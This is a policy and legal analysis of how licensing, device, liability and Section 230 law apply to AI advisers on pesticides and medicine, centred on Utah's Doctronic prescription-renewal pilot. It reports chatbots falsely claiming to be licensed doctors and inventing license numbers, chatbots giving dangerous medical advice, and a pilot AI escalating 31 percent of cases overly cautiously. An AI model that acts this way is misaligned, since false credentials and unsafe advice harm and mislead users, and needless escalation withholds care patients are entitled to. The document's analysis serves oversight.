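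The closest thing to a head-to-head test on farms is a competition in Nebraska in which teams manage real plots. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) reports that AI recommendations did well agronomically there, but depended on good data, economic tools and human oversight. Most growers using AI on a phone will have less of this support.

Without a chatbot, many people would have no adviser at all. Reza and colleagues note that Bangladesh has too few public farm advisers to meet demand, and a parent may have a question about a fever at two in the morning. In these cases an imperfect answer can be better than a guess, provided it doesn't give the user the confidence to do something dangerous that they wouldn't otherwise have done. The man who took bromide, for example, didn't need a salt substitute and would have been safer doing nothing.

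The right comparison therefore depends on what the AI system would replace. A system used instead of a physician or a licensed adviser should do at least as well as those professionals do on an ordinary working day. A general chatbot that mostly serves people with nobody else to ask could reasonably face a lower standard for accuracy, but it should still face a high one for recognizing when a question is too dangerous to answer without more facts.

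## Does existing law already cover an AI adviser?

Legislators wrote the licensing laws for pest control advisers, physicians and veterinarians with human practitioners in mind, but some of these laws may still cover the companies that run AI advisers. Whether they do depends largely on what a company says its system is for and whether a licensed person reviews the advice before anyone acts on it.

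### A general chatbot and the almond grower

Suppose the almond grower describes the mites and the north block to a general chatbot, which replies with a product, a dose and a date. Under section 11411 of the *Food and Agricultural Code*, advice about a particular application on a particular piece of property is a recommendation, so the chatbot's reply is probably a recommendation. Section 11410 defines an adviser as any "person who offers a recommendation", but it is much less clear who that person would be in this case.

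The chatbot is not a legal person, but its developer could be, because the code uses "person" for companies too. The definition of a pesticide dealer, for example, covers "any person, including any manufacturer, distributor, or retailer". The developer trains the model, runs the service and often charges for it, so the state could argue that the developer offers the chatbot's recommendations.

A human adviser who takes telephone calls also learns about the field from the grower, which weakens any reply by the developer that it knew nothing about the orchard until the grower described it. The developer has a better argument about the word "offers", because a company that advertises help with essays, computer code and recipes has not obviously offered to advise on mites. The developer could also compare the chatbot to a spray guide that the grower consults before deciding alone, and California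 already lets growers make their own decisions without a license.

Courts have considered a similar problem with legal software. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practiced law without a license. The program chose which legal exemptions each customer should claim, and the seller had advertised its legal expertise. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled against the software Quicken Family Lawyer, but the state legislature quickly exempted such programs if they were clearly labeled as no substitute for a lawyer. These cases suggest that a company can practice a licensed profession through software it markets for that purpose, but they are weaker authority against a general chatbot.

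If California's statute applied, the chatbot could not qualify for a license. Applicants must complete coursework and pass the state's examinations, and a licensed adviser must register in person with the agricultural commissioner of their home county. Whoever makes a recommendation must sign it and include their address. Software could fill in most of the other required entries, but the developer would have to employ licensed people to review and sign each recommendation.

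Applying the statute to a general chatbot would therefore ban it from giving advice about particular fields. A court might hesitate to find such a ban in a law from 1971. But the legislature intended to keep unqualified advisers out, so a court could instead apply the law as written.

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation appears to have published no statement on whether AI advisers need a license. Without such a statement or a court ruling, it is uncertain whether general chatbots need one. The state could plausibly argue that they do, but its case does not look strong.

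### A farm company's own tool

The state would have a much better case against a pesticide dealer that put its own name on a chatbot. This example is realistic because Farmers Business Network, which sells farm chemicals online, launched an AI adviser called Norm in 2023. Section 11410 also covers anyone who claims to be an authority on an agricultural use or solicits sales for one. Both descriptions fit a dealer whose app recommends a miticide that the dealer stocks.

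The code's definition of a dealer includes companies that solicit pesticide sales by making recommendations "through field representatives, or other agents". The legislature probably meant human agents, but the phrase shows that it expected companies to answer for advice given on their behalf.

The dealer also fits the word "person" better than the firm that supplied the underlying AI model, because the dealer chose the tool's purpose and customers. Consumer protection law already treats the statements of a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Chatbot Compliance*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the airline was not responsible for the chatbot's statements.

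FIFRA also forbids sellers to make claims for a pesticide that differ substantially from those in its registration. If a dealer's app told a grower that a miticide registered only for almonds was suitable for grapes, the dealer could be breaking federal law. A general chatbot whose developer sells no pesticides could give the same answer without committing that offense.

The dealer can reduce these risks by making the tool less specific. An app that lists every product registered for mites on almonds, with a link to each label, gives no advice about a particular property. The dealer can also have the tool draft recommendations for a licensed employee.

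### Advice that a licensed adviser signs

California's code does not forbid advisers to use software, so a licensed adviser may sign a recommendation that an AI tool drafted. The adviser is then responsible for it, so if the dose exceeds the label's maximum, the adviser has committed a violation, even if the number came from the software.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the draft, as the Done case showed. An adviser with a good AI tool could sign hundreds of recommendations a day without visiting a field, and each document would look complete. County commissioners could look for this by counting how many recommendations each adviser signs. The rule on unprofessional conduct, which covers only repeated bad recommendations, might be easier to apply, because an adviser who trusts faulty software may repeat one mistake across many orchards within days.

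### Practicing medicine without a license

State medical practice laws generally forbid unlicensed people from claiming to be physicians or doing a physician's work, such as diagnosing and prescribing. California's version, section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, carries a maximum penalty of three years in custody and a $10,000 fine.

A false claim to be a doctor is the easier offense to prove. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania) describes characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. One gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. The state asked a court to order the company to stop its chatbots from unlawfully practicing "medicine and surgery", according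 to Newsday (2026).

The company can argue that users are responsible because they design the characters. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) puts the number of characters at more than 18 million. But the company's model can make up a license number during a conversation, even if the user who asked for a doctor character never wrote one. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other companies' websites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a journalist prompted them.

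A ruling about false credentials would not decide whether a chatbot may recommend a dose after telling users it isn't a doctor. Private lawsuits against OpenAI raise that question more directly. CBS News reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practiced medicine. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Bowen Wan's parents make a similar claim in their lawsuit over her epilepsy medicine, as does the plaintiff in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

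OpenAI's disclaimer helps it show that it did not pose as a doctor. The disclaimer is less useful against the claim that ChatGPT did a doctor's work, since an unlicensed person can't lawfully treat patients just by admitting they have no license. Developers can also argue that their chatbots' answers are protected speech. They could cite the 2024 ruling in favor of the retired Texas veterinarian who advised pet owners by email, and the same argument would apply to AI advice about animals.

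These lawsuits matter most for advice that a patient can follow without a pharmacist. A chatbot cannot by itself get someone a prescription medicine from a lawful pharmacy, because the pharmacist needs a practitioner's order. (Utah's pilots are an exception, made by special agreement.) But no pharmacist checks a patient's decision to stop taking a drug, double the dose of one already in the house, or replace table salt with bromide.

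Several states have stopped relying on these older laws for mental health advice and have passed specific bans, which are listed in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### When advice software is a medical device

FDA does not license physicians, but it regulates medical devices, and software intended for diagnosis or treatment can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

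- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies or drug labels.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

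To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software flag missing patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because people under time pressure are more likely to accept an automated suggestion without checking it. A language model could also have difficulty meeting the condition, because it can give a convincing reason that has little to do with how it produced the answer.

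The table applies the guidance to some of FDA's examples and to advice for patients. The first two entries assume that the physician can review the basis for the advice.

| What the software does | Is it a device? |
|---|---|
| Gives a physician a ranked list of arthritis treatments | No |
| Warns a physician that two drugs interact | No |
| Recommends one antibiotic to a physician, when only one is clinically appropriate | Yes, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
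| Does the same, but also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Yes, and FDA intends to oversee it |
| Recommends a treatment to a patient | Yes, though FDA's other policies may exempt it from enforcement |

FDA's commissioner at the time presented the January revision as a cut in regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental change.

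The rules are stricter for patients' tools because patients are less able to judge the advice, but the chatbots that patients use most get almost no device oversight. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, which FDA infers largely from the company's claims. A developer that sells a general assistant and disclaims medical use can therefore stay outside the rules, while a company that openly builds a tool for choosing medicines may need FDA's permission to sell it. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and that commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA's purview.

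Newer products make the disclaimer less convincing. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, and that both let users connect their medical records. Martin, in *AI in Medicine*, argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device and that FDA should act against it. Martin's argument is strong because a company that invites people to upload their test results should expect them to ask about treatment.

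Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) takes the opposite view, partly because light regulation keeps services cheap. Its example is Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah for $4 each. The article says FDA has not intervened largely because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. That reason is incomplete, since software that does a physician's work is also a product, and FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the extent of the agency's authority over such devices.

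FDA asked for comments on these problems in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's discussion paper covers whether patients face greater risks than professionals, and what to do about a chatbot that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. California's pesticide law is similarly hard to apply to advice that becomes specific one message at a time. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper changes no policy and leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

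Advice software for farms and animals gets even less federal scrutiny. FDA has authority over devices for animals, but companies can sell them without its approval. EPA regulates some pest control devices, such as traps and ultraviolet lamps, but not apps that only recommend pesticides.

### The European Union's device and AI laws

Unlike American law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exclusion for professionals' tools. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, whether a doctor or a patient uses it, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. But the rules depend on the purpose the manufacturer states, so a general chatbot can avoid them in much the same way as in the United States.

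The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment, as it does for most software under Rule 11. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

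Pesticide advice is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and EU medical device law covers only products for people. A chatbot that advises farmers on sprays or animal drugs therefore has few duties under either law beyond telling users that it is an AI system. The directive on pesticide advisers adds little, because it lets each country decide whether uncertified advice is lawful.

### Section 230 and the eBay ruling

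An American company that is sued over its chatbot's advice may claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This is why a gardening forum usually isn't liable when one member gives another bad advice about weedkiller.

Section 230 has already blocked a federal pesticide case. In 2023 the government sued eBay over several kinds of illegal product, including at least 23,000 unregistered, misbranded or restricted-use pesticides. Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the lawsuit in September 2024, holding that Section 230 protected eBay because outside sellers had created the listings and eBay's help with their sales had not contributed materially to what made the products illegal.

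A chatbot's own answer is different, because Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's information. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A seller who writes on eBay that a miticide is safe for grapes is the provider of that claim, but if eBay's own chatbot wrote the same sentence for a customer, eBay would be at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the immunity would not cover content an AI system generates, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have taken the same view.

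Developers can reply that a model draws on other people's text and responds to a user's request, much as a search engine does. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a label and links to it, but much less so when it invents a dose. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

A developer without immunity can still win in court. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because it had no duty to check the book's accuracy and the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that calculates a dose for one patient's weight seems more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

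### Liability instead of licensing

A government could let people who follow bad advice sue for damages instead of licensing AI advisers. Injured users have two main kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury through that failure. In a product liability claim, they argue that the system had a defect, such as a design that lets it give flea treatment doses without checking whether the pet is a dog or a cat. In many US states, they can show a design defect by identifying a safer design that the company could reasonably have used.

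American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death also makes product liability claims, according to EconoTimes.

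The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness, and courts may presume a defect in some technically complex cases. A patient poisoned by following an AI system's advice could claim under the directive. But it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a farmer who loses a sesame crop would have to use ordinary national law.

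An injured person may gain little by alleging that a chatbot practiced without a license. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license was not evidence of negligent treatment, so the patient still had to show that the treatment itself was careless. New York later changed this rule by statute, but the court's reasoning is relevant to AI because no chatbot has a license, but only some chatbot advice is bad.

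The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. AI developers probably do know more, because they can test their systems privately and change them every few weeks. Liability also avoids the cost of examining every system in advance, and it leaves useful advice available to people who have no other adviser.

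Liability works badly when companies can't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Suppose a safety feature costs $30,000 and would prevent a $100,000 crop loss. The feature is worth building. But if a grower has only a 10 percent chance of winning compensation, the company expects to pay:

0.10 × $100,000 = $10,000

The company would save money by leaving the feature out. Growers might well be unlikely to win in court, because they often can't tell why a treatment failed. A grower who followed advice to spray more than the label allows has also broken the law, and a court may therefore reduce the award.

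A saved conversation gives the victim better evidence than a talk with a salesperson would. Liability is therefore most useful for sudden, serious injuries with a clear cause. It does little about antibiotic resistance, drug residues in milk or low levels of spray drift, where victims can't trace the harm to one recommendation. Licensing is easier to justify there because it can prevent bad advice that nobody would sue over. The case for prevention is also strong for fatal overdoses, even when the cause is obvious, because compensation comes too late for the patient.

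If a professional signs the AI system's advice, a court also has to divide responsibility between the professional and the developer. Under existing malpractice law, the physician who accepts a bad recommendation is the obvious person to sue. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, since they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is reasonable for faults that a physician couldn't detect, such as a change to the underlying model. But a physician who signs a tenfold overdose should still be held responsible, because any prescriber should notice it. Utah's agreements with AI prescribing companies include terms on liability, so the question there is not left entirely to the courts.

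## Could an AI system be certified as an adviser?

Utah has let several companies test AI prescribing on patients, though it has not certified any AI system to practice medicine. Its agreements with the companies set out what each system may do, who checks its work and how a company can qualify for less oversight. They are the closest working example of what certifying an AI adviser would involve.

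### A temporary exemption for one product

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. Utah permits this under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state relaxes a named state rule for one company's AI product, for a limited time and on conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office can grant this relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. Office director Zach Boyd, state Division of Professional Licensing director Mark Steinagel and Doctronic chief executive Matt Pavelle signed the company's agreement for the parties.

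The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The Division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practicing without a license, when the AI authorizes a renewal within the agreed terms. It also relaxes some telehealth rules. The agreement does not make the AI a practitioner. All other state and federal laws still apply, and the Office can end the agreement at any time.

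### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a man in Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He creates a Doctronic account, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The AI checks that the name on the bottle is his and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription at a different dose, a physician takes over the case.

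The AI next asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The AI must hand over cases that are complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists are told that an AI system produced the order, and they can also refer it to a Doctronic physician.

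The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on its formulary, a list of about 190 that includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Formularies in Utah's other renewal pilots have as few as 20 drugs.

### Whose license is on the prescription?

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

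Every prescription carries a physician's name and provider number, even in the last phase, probably because Utah can relax its own licensing rules but can't waive the federal requirement for an order from a licensed practitioner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through a protocol physicians have set for the AI. No court appears to have decided whether a protocol meets the federal requirement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

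The physician's license offers patients less protection than the state's description suggests. The Office tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the licensing authority has given up its usual means of making that physician check the AI's work.

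The exemption probably doesn't cover physicians in the first phase, because they review each renewal and don't just lend their names. In the third phase, thousands of renewals could carry the name of one physician who never read them. This resembles the arrangement at Done, although Utah knows about this one, excludes stimulants and requires checks on a sample of renewals.

The state also requires companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI before they enroll any patients. The main terms of Doctronic's agreement do not mention insurance, but the company says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible for mistakes in the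 same way as a doctor who signs a prescription.

Doctronic's 12 months ran out in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether Utah extended them. The Office's public answers still describe an extension as a decision it has to make. Utah is continuing with AI prescribing in general. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on October 6 that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

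### From renewals to first prescriptions

A renewal relies on a diagnosis a clinician has already made. Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI may diagnose mild acne and recommend a first prescription. The table compares this pilot with Doctronic and with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Legion entries come from the Utah Department of Commerce.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
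|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injectables | Controlled substances, antipsychotics | Oral drugs; severe acne; patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding |
| Review at first | One physician, before dispensing | One physician, before dispensing | Two independent physicians, before dispensing |
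| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a rule that forces the system to block or escalate a case. For example, Legion's AI must hand over a patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. If a Nolla patient suffers a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

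Nolla's formulary looks safe for the individual patient. It includes tretinoin, azelaic acid and clindamycin but excludes isotretinoin. But clindamycin is an antibiotic, so prescribing it widely could add to resistance. Comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' decisions would not detect this harm if the physicians also prescribed too much clindamycin.

August AI also has a renewal pilot, and Expect Fitness may screen patients and give them physical therapy exercises. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, officials asked for help with about 40 more proposals.

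### The first five months

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026, and Utah published results from its first five months in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them and asked for more information in the other 9 percent. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

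The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of requests. Physicians judged 69 percent of these escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would still have lacked any physician's approval after the second review.

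The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because only the disputed cases got a second review, which could raise the approval rate above 91 percent but not lower it. A second physician reviewing every recommendation might have objected to some that the first approved.

The same problem affects the state's claim to the Medical Licensing Board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. To measure how often physicians agree, Doctronic would have needed two opinions on ordinary cases as well as disputed ones, and Nolla's first phase will provide such opinions.

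Still, the AI escalated more than a quarter of requests, so it was not simply approving everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents in about three months, and that the disagreements it had seen carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

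### The Medical Licensing Board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of the pilot only after it was live. In a letter of April 20, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards.

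The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and Steinagel replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting. Their answer gave a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but didn't address the board's worry about what happens when physicians stop checking each case.

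The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considers whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts search shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show a failing kidney, a pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug.

The Office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. A strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, because by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also points out that covering clinicians often rush ordinary renewals as they work through a queue of requests.

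A weak point in the argument for making records optional is its assumption that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter. It also proposes requiring laboratory results for patients taking certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

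The memorandum also made stricter proposals. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and refer any positive answer to a physician. Doctronic would have to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Its cap on damages, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, would no longer apply to renewals.

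The state has since removed two drugs from the formulary: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. Drugs now advance to the second phase in groups, and each group first needs 250 prescriptions and the Office's approval. The Office and the board have also set up a joint working group, and outside evaluators will examine new proposals. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but its objections seem to have made the pilot safer.

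### How many cases are enough?

A test of 250 cases can reveal common mistakes but says little about rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An AI system with a true serious error rate of 1.2 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error. So if a system does get through 250 cases without one, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 1.2 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

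| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The third row is the combined size of Doctronic's first two phases, as originally agreed. The study by Avery and colleagues found that English general practitioners made severe errors in about 1 in 550 prescriptions. An AI system would need about 1,650 cases without a severe error to show that it does at least that well, so Doctronic could complete both phases without one and still not have shown that it matches those doctors. The comparison is rough because renewals are easier than many of the prescriptions in the English study, but easier work should also lead to fewer errors.

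The formula also assumes that each case is an independent test, but Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many Doctronic patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with all three drugs. Three successes with one patient are therefore weaker evidence than successes with three different patients.

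Counting each drug group separately is an improvement, because a system that does well with allergy tablets may still do badly with blood thinners. But it still allows a serious error rate of about 1.2 percent in each group. A regulator could keep full review longer for the groups where an error could kill, and relax it sooner for the others.

### Agreement is not safety

Even with a large sample, a test that measures only how often a program agrees with physicians could miss dangerous errors. Suppose renewal would be dangerous in 15 of every 1,000 requests. A program that approved every request would agree with a careful physician 98.5 percent of the time. It would meet Legion's first threshold for agreement while approving all 15 dangerous renewals.

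Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is a better safety measure because it applies directly to the cases where approval could do harm. Few such cases may turn up by chance, but an examiner could add them, for instance by sending simulated patients, as researchers did to test pharmacies. One of these patients could ask to renew lisinopril, which can injure a fetus, and mention a new pregnancy only if asked. This would test whether the AI asks the right question, which Doctronic's reviewers couldn't fully judge from the information the AI had gathered.

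The reviewers should also make their own decision before they see the AI's, or they may be inclined to accept its answer. Somebody also has to follow the patients afterwards, because two physicians can agree on a renewal that puts the patient in the hospital a month later.

Tests should include dishonest users too. The Office disclosed that an outside team had tried to make Doctronic's system fail and had found potential vulnerabilities. It concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. That conclusion is more reassuring about a patient renewing lisinopril than about someone who lies to get a drug.

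### When the model changes

A physician changes little in the week after passing an examination, but an AI company can replace its model overnight, and the new model may answer differently. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, gave different answers when asked about grazing land.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promised to update its system regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training the AI. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overly cautious. That might help patients, but it could also cause the system to miss dangerous cases more often, and the first five months of results would describe a version no longer in use. TechTarget reports that Mello has warned that vendors may make significant changes after a system is accepted without facing the original level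 of scrutiny.

A certificate should name the exact version tested, including the underlying model, its instructions, the databases it searches and the formulary. For a small change, the company could rerun a large set of stored cases and show the regulator every answer that differed. But stored cases contain the old version's questions, so they can't be used to check whether the new version has stopped asking about pregnancy. A replacement model should go through new simulated consultations and another period of physician review.

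### Proposals to license AI like a practitioner

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal definition that requires a human prescriber. An AI system could count as a practitioner if the state authorized it to prescribe and FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it as a device. The bill would not immediately allow chatbots to prescribe, because FDA has not authorized any device that uses generative AI. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

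In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing clinical AI much as states license people, though they consider independent practice by AI a stretch for now. Under their plan, summarized in CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, a developer would obtain a license for its base model, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice and minimum performance.

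"Digital boards" would then handle complaints, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They could put a system on probation, require a repair, or suspend or revoke its license. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Under a restricted license, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for mistakes. As the AI gained autonomy, liability would move to the developer. This divides liability more clearly than Utah's arrangement, where a physician's name stays on every prescription even if the physician does very little.

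Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the licensing approach, particularly for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. An editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two practical difficulties: deciding who is responsible for the system and finding regulators with enough expertise.

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, also calls the state's pilot a flawed regulatory playbook and urges wariness. Utah may still move toward Bressman's position. Its presentation to the Medical Licensing Board lists physician-style licensing as one of four long-term options. Under that option, an FDA evaluation would take the place of medical school, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. The other options are practice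 under a physician's oversight, evidence from clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a system's life.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) assumes that people will use AI for health care whatever legislators do, and argues that cautious laws have pushed patients toward unregulated consumer tools. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice partly support this argument, since those users had no formulary, hard stops or physician. But the argument only supports offering a tested service. It doesn't establish how much testing it needs.

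### What software can inherit from a human license

Of the licensing rules for human advisers, limits on what they may recommend transfer best to AI systems. A nurse or pharmacist has to remember the limits of the license and may exceed them under pressure. Ordinary code can block every drug that is not on the formulary, whatever the language model recommends. Utah now expects any future proposal for new prescriptions to include fixed rules of this kind.

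AI systems can also take examinations, and much longer ones than a person could, since a system could answer 10,000 cases in a day. But an examiner who asks a medical graduate 300 questions can assume a good deal about what the examination didn't test, because the graduate has spent years working with patients under supervision. An AI system may answer the same 300 questions correctly and still fail at something no graduate would get wrong, so its examination also has to cover basic competence.

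Software is also easier to retest, since a regulator can require a test at every update instead of relying on continuing education. Utah's phases are a reasonable equivalent of supervised training, provided the company can't move to the next phase just by reaching a certain number of cases.

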